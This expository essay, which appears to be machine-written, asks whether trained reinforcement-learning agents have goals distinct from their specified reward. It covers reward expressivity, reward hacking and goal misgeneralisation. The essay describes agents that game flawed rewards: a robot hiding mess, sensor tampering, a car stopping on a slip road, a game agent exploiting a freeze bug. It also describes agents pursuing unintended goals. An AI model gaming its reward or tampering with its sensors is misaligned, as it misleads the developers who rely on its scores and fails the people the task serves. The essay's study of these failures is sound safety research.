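# Whether trained AI agents have success conditions of their own, distinct from the reward their developers specify

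## Reward, trained agents and four ways to judge an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The only evaluation its actions receive is a number, the reward. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play chess and Go, programs that control robots, and (as a late stage of training) programs that hold conversations. An action's *success condition* is whatever must be the case for the action to count as having succeeded by a given standard, and an action can be judged by more than one standard. Since training pushes a program towards behaviour that earns more reward, it is natural to say that the program succeeds when it earns reward and fails when it does not, but a trained program might have a success condition that differs from this one.

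### How training works

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes a loop between an *agent*, which learns and makes decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent receives a representation of the environment's current *state* and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and enters a new state. The word "agent" does not imply a mind here. Sutton and Barto explain in a footnote that they prefer it to the engineers' term "controller" because a wider audience understands it.

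A simple example environment is a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 4 and can step left or right. A coin lies somewhere in the corridor. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An attempt ends when the agent touches the coin or a time limit runs out. A state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell.

The rule "1 for touching the coin, 0 otherwise" is the *specified reward*, the function that the developers write. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that the agent receives during training. The two usually agree, but if a faulty sensor registers a coin whenever the agent reaches the right-hand wall, the reward signal will contain a 1 where the specified reward is 0. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside the robot's body,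 because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a convention for stating problems, and a real sensor can still break or be tampered with by the agent.

What the learning algorithm tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. In the discounted version, later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

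Suppose γ is 0.9 and the coin is in cell 7. An agent that walks straight there from cell 4 receives the rewards 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. An agent that first steps left and then walks right needs five steps, so discounting reduces its return to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

A *policy* is the mapping from states to actions (or to probabilities of actions) that the agent follows. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the policy is "go right" and the coin is in cell 7, cell 6 has a value of 1, cell 5 has 0.9, cell 4 has 0.81, and so on.

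Most of the methods in the textbook learn by estimating such values. In the corridor, the estimates might all start at zero, with the agent wandering about. The first time the agent steps from cell 6 onto the coin, it receives a reward of 1, and the algorithm raises its estimate for stepping right from cell 6. Later, the agent steps from cell 5 into cell 6, which now has a high estimate, so the algorithm raises the estimate for stepping right from cell 5 as well. Credit spreads backwards along the corridor until stepping right has a higher estimate than stepping left in every cell. The policy is to take whichever action has the higher estimate.

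Sutton and Barto also describe evolutionary methods, in which developers run many fixed policies, keep the ones that collected the most reward, add random variations of them, and repeat. The developers use the reward to choose which policies to keep, but no individual policy uses it. So even during training, an agent trained on a reward need not use that reward in anything it computes.

After training comes *deployment*, when people put the agent to use. Developers often freeze the policy at this point, so the updates stop and nobody needs to compute the reward any more. As Sutton and Barto observe, the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour, so a frozen agent in an unchanged corridor walks exactly as it did before. Such an agent receives no reward, so saying that it succeeds when it "earns reward" can only mean that it would have scored well if someone were still computing the reward.

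### The goal of the problem and the goal of the agent

Sutton and Barto describe maximising total reward as the agent's sole objective, so they do not distinguish the agent's goal from the reward. Their reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. If we read this as a description of what every trained agent pursues, it implies that trained agents have no success conditions distinct from the reward.

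It makes more sense as a claim about how to set problems. The same textbook distinguishes reinforcement learning problems from the methods that solve them, and traces many confusions to a failure to do so. Reward is part of the problem because it defines the task. A trained policy is what one method produced after a finite amount of training in a limited range of states. Defining the problem cannot settle whether that policy has the goal that defines the problem.

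### The shopping list

Philosophers of action can use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) to ask what makes behaviour mistaken. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has "butter" on his list but puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in his performance, and he would hardly correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective writes "butter" when the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in the record, and he corrects it by altering his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Even if the two lists are identical, they differ in whether the list or the contents of the basket should be changed when the two don't match. Philosophers now call this difference *direction of fit*.

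A success condition, like the shopper's list, is a standard for the action to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Anscombe holds that the shopper's understanding of what he is doing sets the standard for what he does.

A success condition is also different from a signal of success. The same entry reports Donald Davidson's example of a man who writes heavily on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is making them. He succeeds if all ten copies are legible, and that depends on the bottom sheet, which he can't see. By analogy, a number that a machine receives may be good evidence that some condition holds without being that condition.

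Anscombe points out that the relation between list and basket is the same whether the man wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. The list expresses an intention if he wrote it and has the role of an order if she did, but the margarine is his mistake either way. This matters for trained agents because we can show that an agent's behaviour is subject to a standard, and that a shortfall is a fault in the behaviour, without showing whose standard it is.

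A stranger at the shop door could check the shopper's basket against a list the shopper has never seen. Even if everything matched, the stranger's list would have had no part in filling the basket. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine distinguishes rules that *fit* behaviour from rules that *guide* it. A rule fits behaviour whenever it truly describes it, but guides behaviour only if it is one of the causes. Quine adds that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. In his example, boys learn English from two different systems of rules, half of them from each, and all end up sounding alike. Both systems therefore fit all the boys, though each guides only the half who learned from it.

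Quine's demand that the rule be stateable excludes every infant and animal, as well as the corridor agent. A weaker requirement is that something in the agent tracks the standard, or how far the agent has strayed from it, and corrects the behaviour accordingly. Philosophers disagree about how much to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes the standard theory, on which an action is intentional only if mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have such states. Others ascribe them to animals whenever doing so best explains what the animals do, though sometimes a mere drive, with no represented content, explains the behaviour just as well. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, holds that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler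 kinds of agency. Trained agents range from small lookup tables to very large neural networks, so one answer may not cover them all.

### Moving the coin

Suppose that throughout training the developers leave the coin in cell 7. Then they test the trained agent with the coin in cell 1. Three policies give these returns from cell 4:

| Policy | Coin in cell 7 (training) | Coin in cell 1 (test) |
|---|---|---|
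| Go right | 0.81 | 0 |
| Go to the coin | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Step left once, then go right | about 0.66 | 0 |

Training eliminates the dawdling policy, but it rewards "go right" and "go to the coin" equally. Excluding cases where the agent is already on the coin, there are 42 combinations of agent's cell and coin's cell, and training includes only the six with the coin in cell 7. Both policies step right in all six, so they visit the same states, take the same actions and receive the same rewards, with a return of 0.81. Which of the two policies training produces must therefore depend on something besides the reward, such as how the program encodes its input or the initial values of its parameters.

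The test is *out of distribution*, meaning that it puts the agent in a situation of a kind that did not occur in training. There are six combinations with the coin in cell 1, and the policies disagree in every one. They resemble Quine's two sets of rules in that both fit everything the agent did in training, except that his rules went on agreeing afterwards. (Researchers have since trained real agents, in richer games, that go the way of the corridor agent that walks right.)

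The coin is in cell 1, but the agent walks away from it to cell 7 and stays there. Has the agent failed?

### Four standards

That depends on which list one holds against the basket.

One way to judge an action is by the *intended standard*, which is what the developers want the agent to achieve, whether or not they have written it down correctly. If they wanted an agent that fetches coins, this one has failed. But they may have wanted an agent that reaches the far end of the corridor and used the coin only as a convenient way to mark the spot, in which case it has succeeded despite scoring 0. The agent's walk is the same in both cases, but the verdict changes because this standard depends on facts about the developers.

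The *specified reward* gives a return of 0 where 0.81 was available, which looks like a clear failure. Intermediate returns are harder to classify. The policy that took longer than necessary to reach the coin did touch it, but its return fell short of the maximum. A reward function ranks outcomes but doesn't set a threshold for success, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to add one.

Sutton and Barto describe a recycling robot that receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Ignoring discounting, a day with ten cans and one rescue scores 7, while a day with six cans and no rescue scores 6. By the specified reward, the first day was better. The person who had to carry the robot home may disagree, and if so, the specified reward differs from the intended standard even in this ordinary case.

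The next way to judge an action is by the trained agent's *pursued goal*, the outcome that its behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations unlike training. If that goal is to be at the right-hand end, the walk to cell 7 was a success. Anyone who watched the training and concluded that the agent had learned to fetch coins would then be in the detective's position, because the mistake was in their record and not in the agent's performance.

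This move needs a constraint, because an observer who revises the goal after every surprise will end up crediting the agent with one it cannot miss, which is no use as a standard for judging its actions. If being at the right-hand end is a success condition for this agent, the agent must be able to fall short of it. Suppose a patch of ice in cell 6 keeps sliding the agent back. If the agent is pursuing the right-hand end, it fails when it keeps setting off again and never arrives. But a policy that simply steps right, whatever the result, would look the same on the ice. In a straight corridor, nothing distinguishes pursuing the right-hand end from having a habit of stepping right, and if the agent only has the habit, there may be no pursued goal for it to succeed or fail by.

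The last standard is the agent's *own standard*, which belongs to the agent in a stronger sense than being applied to it by others. There is no agreement on whether the walk succeeds by this standard. The agent may not have a standard of its own, in which case it has neither succeeded nor failed by that measure. Philosophers disagree about what the stronger sense requires. Some look to the history that shaped the agent, some to an aim that anything must have to count as acting at all (a constitutive aim), and some to the way a living thing keeps itself going.

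### Design objectives and the agent's goals

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, makes a coarser distinction between an agent's *design objectives*, which someone designed it or some process selected it to do well at, and the *agent's goals*, which the agent itself wants to achieve. Insects sustain elaborate societies through instincts that evolution gave them, without understanding what those instincts are for. Ngo suspects that the same is true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that learned to play complex video games very well and may be competent at their design objectives without understanding what those objectives are.

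Ngo also describes a case much like the corridor. Developers reward an agent each time it solves a maths problem, in a training environment where all it can do is think. The agent's goal could now be to get maths problems solved by any means, or to solve them only by thinking. The two goals called for the same behaviour in training, but they would call for very different behaviour in an agent that could get hold of more computers. Ngo's point is that developers reinforce some behaviour in some context, so "giving an AI a goal" is not a single act with an obvious result. What goal the agent ends up with, if any, remains to be found out.

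Ngo judges whether an agent has goals by looking at its cognition. He thinks it isn't enough for behaviour to fit some goal, since practically any behaviour maximises *some* mathematical function. He lists six traits, each a matter of degree: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it, considering many possible plans, choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes, being sensitive to effects that are distant or far in the future, being internally unified behind the chosen plan, and being flexible when circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these traits, and a satellite navigator that reroutes drivers around traffic chooses plans by their outcomes to a small degree. If the corridor agent is only a lookup table, it is similar to the calculator. So on Ngo's approach one should hesitate to credit it with goals, however purposeful its walk to cell 7 looks.

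He draws the line in the right place, but each side of it covers two things that can differ. "Design objectives" covers both what the developers want and the reward they wrote down, which are not always the same, as the recycling robot shows. "The agent's goals" covers both the outcome that the behaviour is organised around and a standard that is the agent's own in some stronger sense. Even if an agent steers towards an outcome with great skill and flexibility, one can still ask whether missing it would be a failure *for the agent*, or only by a measure that its makers or observers apply.

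One remaining question is whether agents that developers actually train can competently meet one of these standards while missing another. The corridor example shows only that this is possible in principle. Another is whether any of the standards can be the agent's own. A yes to the first question would not imply a yes to the second. If a man goes shopping with his wife's list and comes home with the wrong things, that alone does not show that he had a list of his own.

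## The gap between what developers intend and the reward they write

Developers can fix the recycling robot's reward by raising the penalty for a flat battery from 3 to 10. A day with ten cans and a rescue then scores 0 and a day with six cans and no rescue still scores 6, so the specified reward ranks the two days as the person who had to carry the robot home would. Developers can't close every gap between the intended standard and the specified reward by choosing better numbers, because some standards can't be expressed that way, and sometimes they have good reason to leave the gap open.

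### Standards that no reward can express

If Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is right, developers can write any goal as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Reward is then the language Alice uses to convey the task, and the question is which tasks it can express.

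The simplest kind of task they consider is a *set of acceptable policies*. They restrict Alice to *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Such a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected return than every unacceptable one. (In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal expected returns.) They prove that for some combinations of environment and task, no Markov reward expresses the task. The same is true if the task is a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

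Rewarding each action separately can't always express what developers want. Suppose a delivery robot passes through two doorways in turn, keeping to the left or right of each. Its developers don't mind which side it takes as long as it takes the same side both times, so that people know what to expect. The robot gets a reward of *a* for going left at the first doorway or *b* for going right, then *c* for left at the second or *d* for right. The acceptable policies, left-left and right-right, have returns of *a + c* and *b + d*, while the unacceptable ones have returns of *a + d* and *b + c*. If each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one, the acceptable returns would add up to more than the unacceptable ones. But both pairs add up to *a + b + c + d*, so no choice of rewards can achieve this. Discounting doesn't help, because it scales *c* and *d* by the same factor.

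The developers can avoid this problem by giving the robot a memory. If the state includes the side the robot took at the first doorway, they can give it a reward of 1 for taking that side again. So the theorem applies to a task together with a particular description of the world, and some failures disappear when the description includes more detail.

It also matters that the task was a *set* of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a test for when a set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. A set passes exactly when it contains all the policies, and only those, that choose from a fixed list of acceptable actions in each state. A single policy that picks one definite action in each state always passes, because the developers can give a reward of 0 for the listed action and −1 for anything else, though developers who already know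 the right action in every state have little need for reinforcement learning. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because whenever that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is too.

Developers could also give the agent a reward made up of several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Using several numbers departs from the reward hypothesis, which is about a single number.

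### What a goal must be like for a reward to express it

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They also assume that one policy is better than another only if it eventually leads to a better distribution of histories. On this reading, a Markov reward expresses the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

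- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

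The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. The fifth is new, and it is what makes the reward Markov. With all five in place, the value *u* of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The value of a sequence of steps is the reward for the first step plus the discounted value of the rest. The doorway task breaks the fifth axiom because the better choice at the second doorway is left after going left at the first, but right after going right. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it.

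Some ordinary goals violate the other axioms. Suppose the developers of a robot taxi want it to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy on average. A slow route uses 10 units and earns 5, while a fast route uses 12 and earns 9. The slow route is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the taxi drives only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise stays parked, using and earning nothing. The slow route then averages 5 units and earns 2.5 on average, while the fast route averages 6 units and earns 4.5. Both are within the limit, so the fast route is now better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example with the same structure.

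Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some people think values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared. Developers who agree would have to make up relative weights for these values before they could write a reward, so the reward would contain a judgement that was not part of their intent.

Bowling and colleagues first prove their theorem for an agent's preferences about its own observations, then adapt it to the preferences of a designer, who may observe things the agent does not. The theorem could hold for both parties even if their rewards differed. If a trained agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some Markov reward expresses them, but the theorem does not imply that this is the reward the developers wrote. For example, if the corridor agent really is pursuing the right-hand end, one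 could describe it as maximising a reward for being there, although nobody specified such a reward. So even if a reward could express every possible goal, an agent's success conditions might not be the ones in its specified reward.

### When one reward can stand in for another

If the standard developers intend has the form of a reward, but they write a different reward, the two can be compared by how they rank policies. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't measure the gap. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, and gets one only through the preferences that the whole reward function expresses. Doubling every reward leaves those preferences unchanged.

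Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their definition on rankings. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. Relative to an environment and a set of policies, the two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

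Two rewards are *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another never raises the score under one reward while lowering it under the other.

Take a cleaning robot with three possible policies:

| Policy | Intended return | Written return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 8 |
| Hide the mess | 2 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning and hiding both score higher than doing nothing under either reward, but the two rewards rank cleaning and hiding in opposite orders, and one reversal is enough to make them hackable. If training moves the robot from doing nothing to cleaning, both returns rise. If it then moves the robot to hiding, the written return rises by 1 and the intended return falls by 8. Developers who watched only the first move would have thought the written reward was a good one, and in a loose sense it is, since the correlation between the two columns is about 0.57.

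Lowering the written return for hiding from 9 to 7 gives both rewards the same ranking of the three policies (clean, hide, do nothing), so they are unhackable on this set. The reversal returns if the robot can also toss a coin at the start of the day to decide whether to clean or do nothing. Tossing the coin has an intended return of 5 and a written return of 4, while hiding the mess has an intended return of 2 and a written return of 7. If the robot can use any odds, the only written return for hiding that avoids all reversals is 1.6, which makes every written return 0.8 times the intended one.

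Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general situation. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, Markov rewards, and a set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where the agent's action probabilities can vary slightly in any direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. The set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state meets the condition. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies also meet it, so developers can't avoid the result by considering only good or predictable agents.

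If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them differ in how often they visit states and take actions there, some other reward is unhackable with respect to the intended one even though it ranks the policies differently. In an example from the same paper, someone wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cares about all three equally. A reward that gives equal credit for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot just chooses which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

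Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. A reward counts as hackable if it reverses the correct order of even one pair of policies, however small the difference and even if training would never reach them. They remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so a reward that fails to rank that policy highly does little harm. Hackability means that a policy can score better while producing a worse result, but experiments have to test whether this happens in practice.

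### What happens when agents get better at scoring

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's COVID response, insulin dosing, and the video game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and evaluated them by a reward representing what a designer would really want.

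"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts faults in written rewards into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic. In *misweighting*, the reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by counting carbon emissions too little relative to commuting time. An *ontological* fault uses a different measure for the same concept, as when the reward measures congestion by average speed instead of average commuting time. A fault of *scope* applies the measure to too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

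Pan and colleagues then made the agents' neural networks larger. For five of the nine rewards, the intended return fell, and in four cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly. In the clearest example, a car has to join a busy motorway, and the agent is rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other drivers a little, but larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but average commuting time also rose because the stopped car never reached its destination.

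Not every fault did damage. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while firing as little as possible, and used the game's ordinary score as the intended standard. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and so they scored more points as well. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot.)

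In the merging example, the small and large networks trained on the same reward. The small ones also met the intended standard, but only because they weren't capable enough to find a policy that scored well on the reward and failed that standard. This difference in behavior doesn't show that the small networks were aiming at short commutes and the large ones at high speeds. The two ways of scoring traffic already differed before there was any agent.

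### Paying for the means

Some faults come from how people express what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If an assistant assumes she wants vegetables for their own sake, it will serve her more of them when it could have found her a healthier ice cream.

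In reinforcement learning terms, the assistant has confused reward with value. With the coin in cell 7 of the corridor, cells 6 and 5 had values of 1 and 0.9 because they were near the coin, but the agent received no reward for standing in them. If the developers gave those values as rewards, an agent could step back and forth between the two cells, collecting 1 and 0.9 in turn until time ran out, whereas touching the coin would earn it 1 only once and end the attempt.

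A little of this confusion can be as bad as a lot. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a model with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward *M*. In the common state and at the means, the agent can choose to stay or move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. The agent can always move from the means to the end, but it cannot stay at the end and returns to the common state at the next step.

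Let *M* be 100 and ε be 1/100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. Suppose the written reward is correct everywhere except at the means, where it gives 5 instead of −1. By the written reward, the full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step. The best policy by the written reward is therefore to go to the means and stay there. By the intended reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

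The theorem covers written rewards that are a weighted average of the intended reward and the value function. If the weight on the value function stays above a fixed minimum, however small, the result is this worst policy once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues think real rewards will rarely be exact averages like this, but they expect trouble wherever the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to repeat.

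Marklund and colleagues also show how the confusion between reward and value can arise without anyone writing it in. A common method of learning rewards asks people to choose between short clips of behaviour, and assumes that they choose the clip in which the agent has already collected more reward. But people may look ahead and choose the clip that leaves the agent better placed. The learned reward differs from the value function only by a constant in a model where people look ahead, each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the data are unlimited. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung, which Marklund and colleagues interpret as the same fault.

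### Does there have to be a true reward?

All this treats the written reward as a *proxy* for what the developers really value. That view seems to have a serious problem, because developers may not have a precise reward function in mind for the written one to approximate. If their preferences violate the axioms, such a function may not exist.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes true utility from proxy utility and asks when maximising the proxy does harm. In one example, the good things in the world are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True utility is *x + y*, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. Only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is *x*. Maximising it drives beauty to 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That leaves the world worse off if it began at (3, 3), with a true utility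 of 6, but slightly better off if it began at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under fairly general assumptions, maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. Neth builds on their model to show that maximising the proxy eventually does harm if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every attainable world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The result does not establish how soon the harm would occur.

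The condition requires "true utility" only to order states as better or worse, without assigning them numbers, and Neth notes that the ordering can have gaps. This answers much of the objection, because developers can judge that the hidden mess is worse than the clean room without having a reward function that covers all other outcomes. However, the intended standard is no clearer than the developers' views. Where they have no view, the written reward still ranks the outcomes, but there is no intended ranking for it to contradict.

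### Gaps that developers leave on purpose

In other cases, developers know what they want and deliberately write a different reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From*, a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, treats the choice of reward as an optimisation problem. The designer has an objective for judging the agent's behaviour, and the best candidate reward is the one from which the agent learns to do best by that objective. Singh, Jonathan Sorg and others later called finding this reward the optimal reward problem. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan could use the designer's objective as its reward, but a limited agent may serve the designer better with a different one.

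An extremely short-sighted agent in the corridor considers only the reward for its next step, and chooses at random when there is a tie. With a reward of 1 for the coin and 0 otherwise, both steps from cell 4 give the same reward, so the agent moves at random until it happens to end up next to the coin. If the developers add 0.1 for each step towards the coin and subtract 0.1 for each step away, the agent walks straight there. By the developers' original reward it gets 0.81, the best return available. Because the new reward penalises steps away from the coin as well as rewarding steps towards it, going back and forth gains almost nothing, so a more far-sighted agent would have little reason to delay either.

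Abel and colleagues credit Sorg with the distinction between rewards that define the task and rewards that serve as a trail of breadcrumbs to help the agent learn it. The developers in this example never wanted steps towards the coin for their own sake. They would judge the agent's success by whether it had the coin and ignore the extra reward. So "the agent succeeds when it earns reward" can be wrong even as an account of what its developers count as success.

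### One set of results and three scores

People also have to decide what counts as success when they test a finished system. They can measure its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half of the time. Suppose the system cheats on some of the tasks. Its time horizon might be 10 hours if the testers count cheating as failure, 70 hours if they discard the attempts that involved cheating, and 250 hours if they count cheating as success.

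In this imagined test, the largest figure is 25 times the smallest, although the system behaved the same way in all three cases and only the standard changed. Neth regards benchmarks as proxies too, and thinks it reasonable to revise one when a system passes it without having the ability it was supposed to measure. Such a revision changes how we judge the system's past behaviour, but gives us no new evidence about what the system was trying to do.

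### What exploiting a reward shows about the agent

Suppose that training produces the robot that hides the mess. It earns 9, the highest return possible under the written reward, but it doesn't do what its developers intended. Both the written reward and the intention come from the developers, so nothing in the robot's behaviour so far requires us to say that it has a goal or standard of success of its own.

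An ingenious exploit need not come from a goal-directed policy. Nobody told Pan and colleagues' larger networks to stop the car on the slip road, but the training process searched through a great many policies and kept the ones that scored well. The policy it found may only map "waiting on the slip road" to "stay put". This is especially clear with evolutionary methods, where the developers do the selecting and the individual policies never use the reward. Whether some agents that exploit rewards do aim at reward itself is a question that needs separate evidence.

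When an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, this often shows that it isn't pursuing what its developers intended. If a cleaning robot hides rubbish under a rug, even though it is able to clean and can tell a clean room from one with hidden rubbish, that is good evidence that it isn't pursuing a clean room. If it can't tell the difference, it may be pursuing a clean room and be mistaken about whether it has one. Even when an exploit does show that an agent lacks the intended goal, it doesn't show which other goal the agent has, or whether it has any.

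Tampering needs separate treatment. A robot that rewires its own sensor to report a clean room changes the reward signal without meeting the conditions of the specified reward, so it fails even by the written standard. Skalse and colleagues class tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward function could forbid it, provided that the state records the effects of the tampering. If the written reward does forbid tampering and the agent tampers anyway, one can no longer argue that the agent merely did what the reward specified.

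The robot that hides the mess might be pursuing a room that looks clean, an empty floor or a high score, or it might be following a fixed routine and pursuing nothing. All of these explanations predict the same behaviour as long as hiding the mess gets a high return under the written reward. Telling them apart requires putting the robot in a situation where hiding no longer gets a high return and seeing what it does. If it still goes to some trouble to get the rubbish out of sight, and finds another way when the rug is gone, then it is competently achieving something, even though it does badly by both what its developers intended and the reward they wrote.

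## Goal misgeneralisation: a correct reward and a different goal

The robot that hid the mess had a faulty reward, but an agent can also pursue the wrong thing when its reward is correct. In *goal misgeneralisation*, such an agent keeps its skills in a situation unlike its training, but uses them to bring about something its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using agents that play simple video games. One of those agents behaves much like the corridor agent that walks away from the coin.

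### Keeping the skill and missing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term using two notions. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little further tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

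The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues do require the other goal in their examples to be a non-trivial task, because otherwise an agent stuck in a corner would count as pursuing the goal of staying there.

Shah and colleagues found one example in an agent that DeepMind had built to study how machines learn from watching others. The agent moves through a landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't know at first. It receives a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere. During training, a bot that knew the right order sometimes accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot had gone. They then replaced the bot with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order.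 The agent skilfully followed the new bot to one wrong sphere after another and did far worse than an agent that moves at random. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had access to evidence that the order was wrong.

The same agent can also fail by losing its skill. When Shah and colleagues turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This kind of failure usually does less damage, because an agent that stands still or wanders scores about 0 or 1 in this environment, while one that follows the wrong bot scores well below zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a related problem in agents that plan ahead. If such an agent gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it should act incompetently less often in new situations. But if it evaluates those results by the wrong measure,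 it also gets better at bringing about the wrong results.

The difference from reward misspecification lies in the score. Hiding the mess earned the robot the highest return available under its written reward, whereas an agent whose goal misgeneralises scores badly by the reward that its developers used to train it:

| Failure | Does the agent act competently? | Score by the specified reward |
|---|---|---|
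| Loss of capability | No | Low |
| Reward misspecification | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low |

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single agent can have both a bad reward and a misgeneralised goal. Its developers may specify the wrong reward, and the agent may then learn a goal that matches neither that reward nor what they intended.

### Coins, cheese and keys

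In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

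Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version with an invisible coin. Their agents collected almost as much reward when they couldn't see the coin as when they could, which suggests they only ever got the coin by bumping into it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably.

Another of their agents plays a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner.

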